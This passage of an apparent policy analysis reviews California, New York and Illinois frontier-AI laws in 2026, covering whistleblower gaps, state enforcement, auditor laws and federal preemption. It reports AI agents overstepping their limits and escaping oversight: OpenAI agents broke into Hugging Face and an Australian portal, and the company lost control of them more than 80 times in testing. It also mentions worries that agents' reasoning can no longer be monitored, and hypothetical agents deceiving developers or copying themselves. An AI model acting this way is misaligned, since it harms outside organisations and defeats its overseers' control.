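Early drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, reports that legislators replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September 2025, so that the bill protected only employees with risk-related duties. The California Report had recommended covering contractors and third parties, and SB 1047 would have covered contractors and advisers. AI companies use contractors heavily, including for safety tests, so the change excluded people well placed to notice a problem.

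Letters obtained by the San Francisco Public Press show that opponents came to object strongly to the whistleblower section. It is unknown who asked for the final wording. Senator Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with the trade group TechNet and "technical assistance" from Anthropic. Wiener could not recall the details, and his office declined to name those involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, defended the narrower version, arguing that protecting too many people might lead more of them to use the law unfairly against companies, and that developers had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets.

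SB 53 protects covered employees who report a risk before it causes harm. The investigation's harshest claim, that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, is wrong because it confuses two definitions. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which require harm, determines which employees are covered. The definition of catastrophic risk determines what they can report, and it requires only a foreseeable and material risk. Wiener told the newspaper that he thought the law applied "before or after" harm, and the text supports that reading for covered employees.

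The threshold is still a serious obstacle. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, said that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to know that a risk was large enough. The employee needs only reasonable cause, not proof, but even that is hard to judge for a harm that hasn't happened yet. An employee who expects a model to contribute to 40 deaths has no protection under this part of the law, because the expected harm is below the 50-casualty threshold. Wiener called the section a "very bold new step" because it covers dangers that break no law. That was new in California's general employment law, but federal rules for aviation, cars and railways already protected such reports, including those made by contractors.

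### New York, the EU and the federal bill

The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so New York relies on its general labour law. That law protects employees, former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no threshold of 50 casualties, so danger to one person can be enough. New York therefore protects AI workers better than California does. But workers must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body, and the law mainly helps people who work in New York, while the largest American developers have their headquarters on the West Coast.

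The EU's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, covers contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation. LawAI considers this important in the San Francisco area because both partners in a couple often work in AI there. Unlike SB 53, the directive protects people who go public when danger is imminent or official channels have failed. It applies to breaches of EU law rather than to dangers, but many dangers could also be breaches because the AI Act includes a duty to reduce systemic risk. The AI Office opened an encrypted reporting tool that accepts anonymous reports in November 2025, and the directive began to protect reports about the AI Act on 2 August 2026. A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool, but would probably struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

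Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley, its lead sponsor, tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

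| | Who is protected | What they can report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | All employees for violations of law; only those with risk duties for other dangers | Violations of law; catastrophic risks | In force |
| New York | Employees, former employees and contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | In force |
| EU | Workers, contractors and connected people such as relatives | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | In force |
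| Federal bill | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law and failures to respond to specific dangers | Pending |

The federal bill would fill most of the gaps in California's coverage. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warned in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it could still miss outside evaluators hired to test models and employees who report violations of state AI law. Someone who reported only that a company had broken its SB 53 framework might have to rely on California's law. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats won both houses in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) described them in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* as eager to investigate technology companies, though their plans for AI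 were still unclear.

### What insiders did in 2026

No use of SB 53's whistleblower channels had become public by late November 2026. Many employees spoke openly instead. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of staff at the leading developers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that a researcher at Anthropic resigned after the Hugging Face intrusion and gave warnings that reached lawmakers.

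Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The three denied sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the intrusion. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR (quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that developers were losing the ability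 to monitor how AI agents think, but outsiders can't tell which account is right.

The case shows the limits of SB 53's protection. All three worked on safety, so they were probably covered employees. But talking to METR or Redwood isn't a protected disclosure, because neither is a public authority. Korbak's warnings inside the company could be protected if they went to someone with authority over him and he had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic risk. If he sued and showed that those warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway. The three instead published an open letter, saying they worried that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak".

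SB 53 would have been harder to apply to another dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI denied any connection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. A risk to children from an ordinary product is unlikely to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so she would have needed to report a violation of law to be covered.

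Months before the Hugging Face intrusion, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October, which relied on reporting by the New York Times. SB 53 let covered employees take such a warning to the attorney general if they had reasonable cause to see a catastrophic risk or a breach of the company's framework. It isn't publicly known whether they did. When the attorney general sued OpenAI over the intrusion on 16 November, his office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward and complained that OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The appeal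 doesn't reveal whether any employee had already come forward.

### The first yearly summary

Starting on 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of whistleblower reports. Under the law, as copied in AGORA, the summary need only contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It doesn't have to give the number of reports, describe their subjects or explain what happened next. It must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The office has good reasons to write little, because there are so few large developers that even a short description of a complaint could identify the company and perhaps the person.

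The summary will also miss some reports. Complaints to a company's internal channel go to its directors, not the state. Reports to federal authorities may never reach California. The attorney general could also leave out reports from engineers without risk duties, because the requirement mentions only covered employees.

Until the summary appears, public silence is very weak evidence about whether the channel works. Staff may have had nothing to report, distrusted the channel, or given the attorney general useful evidence that he is keeping confidential. A summary showing no reports would be more informative. Some OpenAI employees had serious concerns in 2026 and were willing to raise them, so a count of zero would suggest that covered employees didn't know about the channel, doubted its protection or preferred other routes. A positive count would show that people used the channel, but not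 whether their information was new or led officials to act. Outsiders could learn more from a retaliation lawsuit, or from a case in which the attorney general cites an employee's testimony, because court filings are usually public.

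## Offices, staff and enforcement

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. He brought the case under laws much older than SB 53. By then, New York had opened one office to apply its RAISE Act and announced another, although the Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

### What California's offices can do

SB 53 created no new regulator. It divided the work among three existing offices, which mostly receive information, give advice or bring lawsuits.

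Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. Cal OES placed the reporting portal under its Cybersecurity Integration Center. A cybersecurity team is a sensible choice to review a report of an AI agent breaking into another company, but it is less clearly equipped to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, or whether the developer tested for this properly.

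Cal OES has little power to follow up on the reports it receives. Suppose a developer files a three-sentence report that a model deceived its monitors. Cal OES must review the report and can ask questions, but SB 53 doesn't let it demand test records, interview engineers, examine the model or write rules requiring longer reports.

The Department of Technology only gives yearly advice on the law's definitions.

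The attorney general can seek fines from large developers that break SB 53, but he can't write rules under it either. He also has general powers, which don't depend on SB 53, to investigate businesses, including by subpoena (a legal order to hand over information), and to sue under other state laws. These powers make him the only one of the three officials who can force a developer to answer questions.

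Little is public about staffing or budgets. Cal OES's page on the law gives no figures for either, so outsiders can't tell how many people read the filings. Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The Romanian news agency Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, citing a Reuters interview with him, describes a programme to build AI expertise inside his office. Neither account gives the number of people he has hired. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers under Bonta, a substantial team for one lawsuit, but they may have no role in checking routine compliance with SB 53.

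Governor Newsom also signed an executive order in September 2026 to speed up AI oversight. It calls for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. SB 1047's shutdown requirement had a similar aim.

### The legal basis of the case against OpenAI

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in September. He said the same month that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. On 30 September he served a subpoena on OpenAI. His announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), mentioned developers' "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks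 but not SB 53.

The lawsuit followed the same course. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisances.

The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges under this law that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also alleges a public nuisance, which is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

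Bonta made no separate claim under SB 53 and isn't seeking the fines it allows. He could still bring SB 53 into the case, because a claim about unlawful practices can rest on a breach of another statute.

The older laws probably suited the facts better than SB 53, because a nuisance claim lets the state challenge the testing itself. To win under SB 53, the state would have to prove that OpenAI broke its framework, missed a required filing or misled people about catastrophic risk. Cal OES had already told legislators that the intrusion fell below the reporting threshold, and OpenAI's framework leaves much to the company's judgement.

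The remedies are also broader than those in SB 53, which provides only for capped fines. A judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests and monitors its agents, and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines could be small by comparison, because the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company, the fines would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The state could, however, ask the court to count violations in a way that produces a larger sum.

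Bonta could have brought these two claims even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53. The lawsuit shows that California can act against a frontier developer, but not that SB 53 made this possible. Even if California wins, the case might not settle what counts as breaking a framework, the question that the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex raised in February.

A victory could, however, bring back some of what legislators dropped from SB 1047. Weighing the danger of a company's testing against its benefits is similar to asking whether the company took reasonable care. If a California court accepted that argument, other developers in the state would have reason to fear the same claim. They would then face something like a duty of care, but through a court ruling rather than the legislative strengthening of SB 53 that incrementalists predict.

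SB 53 could still help the state support its claim that OpenAI misled the public. The claim depends on comparing what the company said about its testing with what it did, and the frameworks and transparency reports the law requires give prosecutors more statements to compare.

### What the investigation has revealed

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleged that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure is the best evidence so far that California's officials can obtain important facts the public lacks. However, they obtained it through an investigation after a public scandal, and SB 53's narrow reporting duty would probably not have covered most of these events.

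Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK, these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been much less serious than a break-in.

The two sides disagree about how much else OpenAI has handed over. The state's complaint accused OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling. A spokesperson said it had briefed the office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). The state disagrees, pointing to an agent that broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics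 in June.

If the state's account is right, even a subpoena didn't get it a full answer within about six weeks. Cal OES can't issue subpoenas under SB 53, so it would have had even less chance of getting a full answer.

The lawsuit may reveal more through discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow cautioned that a settlement before trial could prevent it. No court had ruled on the allegations by late November.

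### Other enforcement steps

The table lists the main steps that state and federal officials took in 2026 against developers of frontier models. It leaves out at least eight state lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on its users.

| Date | Who acted | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation of xAI | Sexual images made with its Grok model |
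| 12 June | 42 state attorneys general, through New York's office | Served a subpoena on OpenAI | Business practices and effects on users |
| September | California's attorney general | Opened a formal investigation of OpenAI | The Hugging Face intrusion |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission | Confirmed an investigation of several AI developers | Dangers to consumers |
| 30 September | California's attorney general | Served a subpoena on OpenAI | Cybersecurity incidents and risks |
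| By 1 October | 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's | Sought information from OpenAI | The Hugging Face intrusion |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI | The intrusion and other incidents |

The June subpoena covered advertising, health data, children and "model sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). It shows that New York's attorney general could coordinate a large investigation of an AI company before the RAISE Act gave her any new powers, but not that her office could evaluate a framework for preventing biological attacks.

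The coalition led by Iowa is harder to reconcile with the idea that disclosure laws create enforcement. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* names Alabama, Arkansas, Texas and Utah among its members. Their attorneys general asked about the same intrusion as Bonta, but did not rely on SB 53. Myrow reports that the 15 states also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. The states evidently needed only a public scandal and ordinary legal powers to start an inquiry.

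By late November, no official had publicly announced a fine or lawsuit under SB 53, so nobody had yet tested the law's penalties in court. The lack of announcements is weak evidence that developers were complying, because the attorney general's office had declined in February to say whether it was investigating the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint.

### New York's new offices

New York's law has a dedicated regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. DIGIT opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers operating in the state must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

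New York requires covered companies to identify themselves by registering, which solves a problem that California still has. Outsiders there can't tell which companies SB 53 covers. National Law Review (2026) advises developers to keep a written record of their computing assumptions and revenue. If a company didn't register, New York officials could at least ask to see its reasoning. The state can act against a company that fails to register, but The Paypers (2026), a financial news site, reported that a spokesperson wouldn't explain how.

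Large developers must pay assessments towards the cost of overseeing them, so DIGIT's funding doesn't depend entirely on legislators' annual budget choices. The payments don't guarantee expertise, though, because the office still has to recruit people whom the same developers would pay much more.

DIGIT will also receive incident reports and internal-use summaries. According to National Law Review, its current guidance sets the deadline for summaries at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends. If the first summary covers January to March 2027, it will be due by 30 April.

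The state also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a public university. The governor first announced it in January 2026 with $55 million in donations and capital. According to The Paypers, the centre is supposed to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. That could give officials technical advice from people the companies don't pay, which matters because the state's framework rules leave much to each developer.

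The centre's access to models is less certain, because the main duties that National Law Review lists for developers don't include giving it an unreleased model. If a company claims in its framework that its safeguards would stop a model from helping with a weapon, the centre could find a gap in the written argument or test the public version. It would probably need the company's consent to test a more capable version that the company uses only in-house.

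On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. The unit will also help other investigators in the office and develop policy proposals, according to EconoTimes. In November, the office was still hiring staff for the unit.

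The policy role is useful to incrementalists because a unit that sees companies avoid a weak duty can propose a stronger one. This is one way a modest law could lead to another. But the unit can't do this until it has cases to learn from.

### The Carnegie report on implementation

In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues advised California on how to put SB 53 into practice. The law had been in force for ten months, but they still considered basic questions open, including which companies the rules should cover, how much detail a framework should contain, and how officials should sort incident information by urgency.

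They also said California still needs to strengthen the group of organisations able to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and might advance extremely quickly. The second recommendation fits the Hugging Face case, which did not have to be reported through the state's incident channel.

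SB 53 gives California few ways to act on this advice. No state office can set a minimum level of detail for frameworks by regulation, so officials would have to rely on voluntary guidance, sue, or ask legislators to amend the law. New York's DIGIT can do more because it can add reporting and publication requirements.

Singer and his co-authors describe "trust but verify" as giving government bodies the power to check what companies claim. That overstates what SB 53 does, since the law lets officials receive claims but gives neither Cal OES nor the Department of Technology the power to inspect the evidence behind them. The attorney general can investigate, but mainly after he has reason to suspect a violation.

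Several contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the subject:

- Michael Chen now works at Cal OES.
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the state's working group, now works at Anthropic.
- Dean Ball, who was in the report's advisory group, now works at OpenAI.
- Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins now work at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

The report discloses these moves and notes that its contributors made them after finishing their work. The moves show how few people know this field well and how easily a state can lose them to the companies it oversees, though they don't show that anyone softened the advice to please a future employer. Chen, who helped write the implementation advice, now works for the office that receives the reports, which is a small gain for California's capacity.

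### Sharing confidential reports among states

New York's law gives other states no right to the reports that developers file under it, even when the reported risks could affect those states too. If a company reported that an unreleased model could disable hospital computers, for example, officials in Ohio would have good reason to want a warning.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential frontier AI reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have, without waiting for Congress or passing new laws. Narayan points out that some serious risks may appear before a model's release, since developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Public transparency reports would come too late for these risks.

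Sharing reports between states is more practical because DIGIT is inside a financial regulator. California may be less willing to share because SB 53 limits who can see internal-use summaries, so New York might be able to send California more than it received. Sharing would also give more people access to trade secrets and details of security weaknesses, so other states would need staff who could interpret the reports and keep them safe.

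Cal OES already pays for California's public bodies to enrol in the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which distributes information about cyber threats among governments. The center could circulate a warning to block a particular method of attack, but access to a developer's assessment of an unreleased model should be more tightly restricted. Attorneys general also cooperate on investigations, as they did in June, although they usually start after something has gone wrong.

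### Capacity on four measures

The table separates what each state had in late November 2026 from what officials had announced or the laws had scheduled.

| Measure | California had | New York had | Announced or scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A legal team for the OpenAI case; no public count of staff on SB 53 filings | DIGIT, and a chosen leader for the ASSET Unit | More staff for the ASSET Unit; Bonta's in-house AI programme |
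| Expertise | A cybersecurity centre and at least one specialist in frontier AI policy at Cal OES | A financial regulator and a new evaluation centre | The centre's reviews of frameworks |
| Legal powers | Fines under SB 53; subpoenas and lawsuits under general law | Subpoenas and lawsuits under general law | RAISE Act fines and DIGIT's power to require more information |
| Information received | Confidential filings; OpenAI's count of over 80 losses of control | Registrations, with the number not public | California's first yearly summaries; New York's first incident reports and quarterly filings |

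Staffing is the hardest measure to assess. The chairs of the European code wanted 100 staff for the EU AI Office's safety unit alone, and neither American state has announced anything on that scale for its frontier law. A state may need fewer people, since it doesn't oversee AI rules for a whole continent. But even a handful of large developers could produce dozens of technical documents a year, and someone has to check them for contradictions.

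New York's system is better designed to build expertise, with a dedicated office, payments from companies and advice from a university centre. California has much more experience of confronting a developer. Bonta's lawyers have issued subpoenas, obtained at least one important admission and gone to court, while New York's frontier regulator has not yet received a mandatory incident report.

California's enforcement experience comes mostly from an office that existed long before SB 53 and used laws that also predate it, so it adds little to the case that disclosure laws build state capacity. New York's offices are better evidence, because DIGIT's oversight of frontier developers and the related evaluation work follow directly from the state's decision to regulate those developers. This evidence will be stronger if, in 2027, DIGIT demands information that a developer didn't volunteer, or the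 Binghamton centre finds a flaw that the developer then has to fix.

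## Whether the first laws led to stronger ones

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. California's legislators had removed a similar requirement from SB 53 ten months earlier. In September 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. Over the same period, the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI on their own.

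### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, mostly follows the California and New York laws. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, as Dougherty reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Its fines match New York's. It adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, for which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in California or New York.

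The auditor can see all materials reasonably needed for the audit. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a California analysis that also covers the Illinois bill, the audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. It must also explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can read the whole report, while the public gets a high-level summary on the developer's website. SB 1047 would have required much the same contents, including the lead auditor's signature.

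SB 315 therefore restores SB 1047's audit, but without the standard of care that SB 1047's auditors would have applied. Suppose a developer's framework promises four tests before each release. The developer runs all four and releases a model with a dangerous ability that none of them could detect. An Illinois auditor could truthfully report full compliance. Scott Wisor, a policy director at the Secure AI Project who helped shape the bill, gave Dougherty a similar example. He called the law "a huge step forward" but wanted outside evaluators to judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release. SB 315 also leaves out SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its shutdown requirement and its rules for computing clusters.

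The law takes effect in two stages. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), developers' disclosure statements to the state and the whistleblower rules start in 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027 and Dougherty gives it as 1 January 2028, so both are partly right.

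SB 315 had broad support even with audits added. The Illinois Senate passed it 52–5 on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it 110–0 six days later. By comparison, SB 53, which had no audits, had passed the California Assembly 59–7. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, though two years earlier OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required yearly audits. The trade association TechNet still objected to SB 315, telling a committee that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them.

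The Illinois audits will probably affect California too. Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls their combined rules a de facto national standard. A developer has little reason to write a separate framework for each state. If it uses one document everywhere, the auditor will check the same promises that bind the company under SB 53. If the published audit summary shows that the company broke one, California's attorney general could have grounds to investigate.

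### California's two auditor laws

California's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a much bolder and more contentious proposal. The attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify AI models as safe (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, later replaced this plan with a state commission that would write safety standards for auditors to apply. In August 2026 legislators dropped the commission as well.

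The law that Newsom signed on 9 September gives the state's Government Operations Agency a narrower job. By January 2028 it must set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. They may take payment from the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. The legal protection is also weaker. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit is now relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

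AB 1405, which Newsom signed with it, regulates the auditors' conduct. The agency must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only those on it may sell or carry out audits of compliance with state AI law. Legislators weakened this bill too, judging by the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The register was originally due in 2027. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it, but the final law covers only jobs sought or accepted during the audit.

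SB 1047 would have mandated audits and required the same agency to write binding rules for them. The 2026 laws restore part of that rule-writing but don't require audits. They also don't bring back SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models, although the commission in earlier versions of SB 813 would have been a rough substitute.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed California bills that had lost their audit requirements during the legislative process, including SB 53 and bills on health care AI and companion chatbots. Business groups had complained that the profession of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards. The committee's explanation was that legislators were interested in audits but had no agreed way of deciding who could conduct them. If the committee is right, SB 813 and AB 1405 remove the main obstacle to a mandatory audit.

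TechNet's behaviour suggests that this is too optimistic. In May it criticised Illinois for requiring audits without established standards, and by July it was opposing California's attempt to write such standards, arguing that state standards would add to a patchwork of rules. The two positions are consistent if TechNet will accept only national standards, but in that case California cannot satisfy it alone.

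The table compares these laws, and the change to SB 53 that OpenAI proposed in August 2026, with SB 1047.

| Measure | What it restores from SB 1047 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits | The standard of care, the ban on risky releases, shutdown and the rules for computing clusters |
| California SB 813 | State criteria for expert auditors | Any duty to hire one, and a standing board |
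| California AB 1405 | Rules on auditors' independence | Any duty to be audited |
| OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 | Some precautions during training and testing | Audits, the ban on risky releases and shutdown |

### OpenAI's proposal for SB 53

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major developer to do so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wanted the law to require that developers monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation and strengthen their security against models that get around internal controls.

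OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That describes the Hugging Face intrusion well but covers little else. The definition might not cover an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing confidential data, deceived its developer, or copied itself within the developer's own network. Still, the proposal would extend SB 53 beyond disclosure, because a company would have to monitor its models even if it hadn't promised to in its framework.

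The request came ten days before the end of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether Senator Wiener or anyone else would take it up in time. Neither of the auditor laws changes SB 53's duties. In November, the Carnegie Endowment was still urging California, in its report on implementing SB 53, to ensure it received enough information about serious incidents, which suggests that no such amendment had passed. The next formal opportunity to change the law is the Department of Technology's first yearly advice, due by 1 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom's office (2025) promoted this yearly advice as one of SB 53's strengths.

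OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules while Congress debates, and those rules eventually become the national standard. The company had been making this case before its agents escaped. In April 2026 Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that California, New York and Illinois could create a "de facto national direction of travel". Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the August request but thought the strategy "seems kinda like normal federalism".

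The argument for aligning state laws helps the incremental strategy only up to a point. It gives a second or third state a good reason to copy the first, and OpenAI's support for SB 315 shows that the company can accept some additions. But the same argument could be used against a state that went much further, for example by banning risky releases, because its law would no longer match the others.

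OpenAI's critics also suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, head of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, argued that mandatory monitoring would create a regulatory "moat" around established developers, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). OpenAI had said much the same in its 2025 letter to Newsom, warning that large firms could absorb compliance costs while "early-stage teams often cannot". OpenAI also wrote that its own new safeguards had required substantial engineering and computing power and had delayed its research.

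How much the rule would shield the largest developers from competition depends on who must obey it. If California applied it only to large frontier developers, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would be exempt. The burden would fall hardest on companies just above the threshold. Monitoring that cost $20 million a year would take 4 percent of revenue at a developer with $500 million and 0.05 percent at one with $40 billion. A rule that takes a larger share of smaller rivals' revenue can still be justified if their models are just as dangerous, and Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary.

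### Federal attempts to limit state laws

While the states were adding rules, the federal government was trying to preempt them, or override them with federal law or policy. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July, three months before Newsom signed SB 53.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order in December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Blocking one requires either a court ruling that it conflicts with the Constitution or valid federal law, or an act of Congress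 overriding it. In 2026 the White House asked Congress, in a legislative framework, to replace burdensome state laws with a national standard.

Some in Congress were considering a national standard stricter than any state's. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that it would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to audit them twice a year. The auditors would check whether a company complied with the law, as in Illinois, but also whether its framework and its efforts to reduce risk were adequate. A federal centre could refer problems to the attorney general. This is the closest proposal to SB 1047's audit since that bill was vetoed, because a company could not pass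 just by following a lax framework.

Preemption could therefore weaken or strengthen regulation. A national version of SB 53 that barred states from adding to it would cancel Illinois's audits before the first one took place. If Congress instead required the audits in the June draft, the country would have stronger rules than Illinois does now, even if states lost the power to go further.

The White House also obtained voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord resembles the Illinois requirement, but no attorney general can enforce it. It doesn't displace state law, though companies could cite it in Congress to argue that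 mandatory state audits are unnecessary.

By late November 2026 Congress had not overridden the laws of California, New York or Illinois, and New York had begun registering developers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expected a chance to pass a national law in early 2027, when the new Congress begins. He wanted that law to include mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. Democrats will control both houses, so Republicans who want to preempt state laws will probably have to offer safety rules in exchange.

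### Whether the incidents or the earlier laws caused the change

The July incidents can't explain the Illinois law. Both houses had passed it by 27 May and Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

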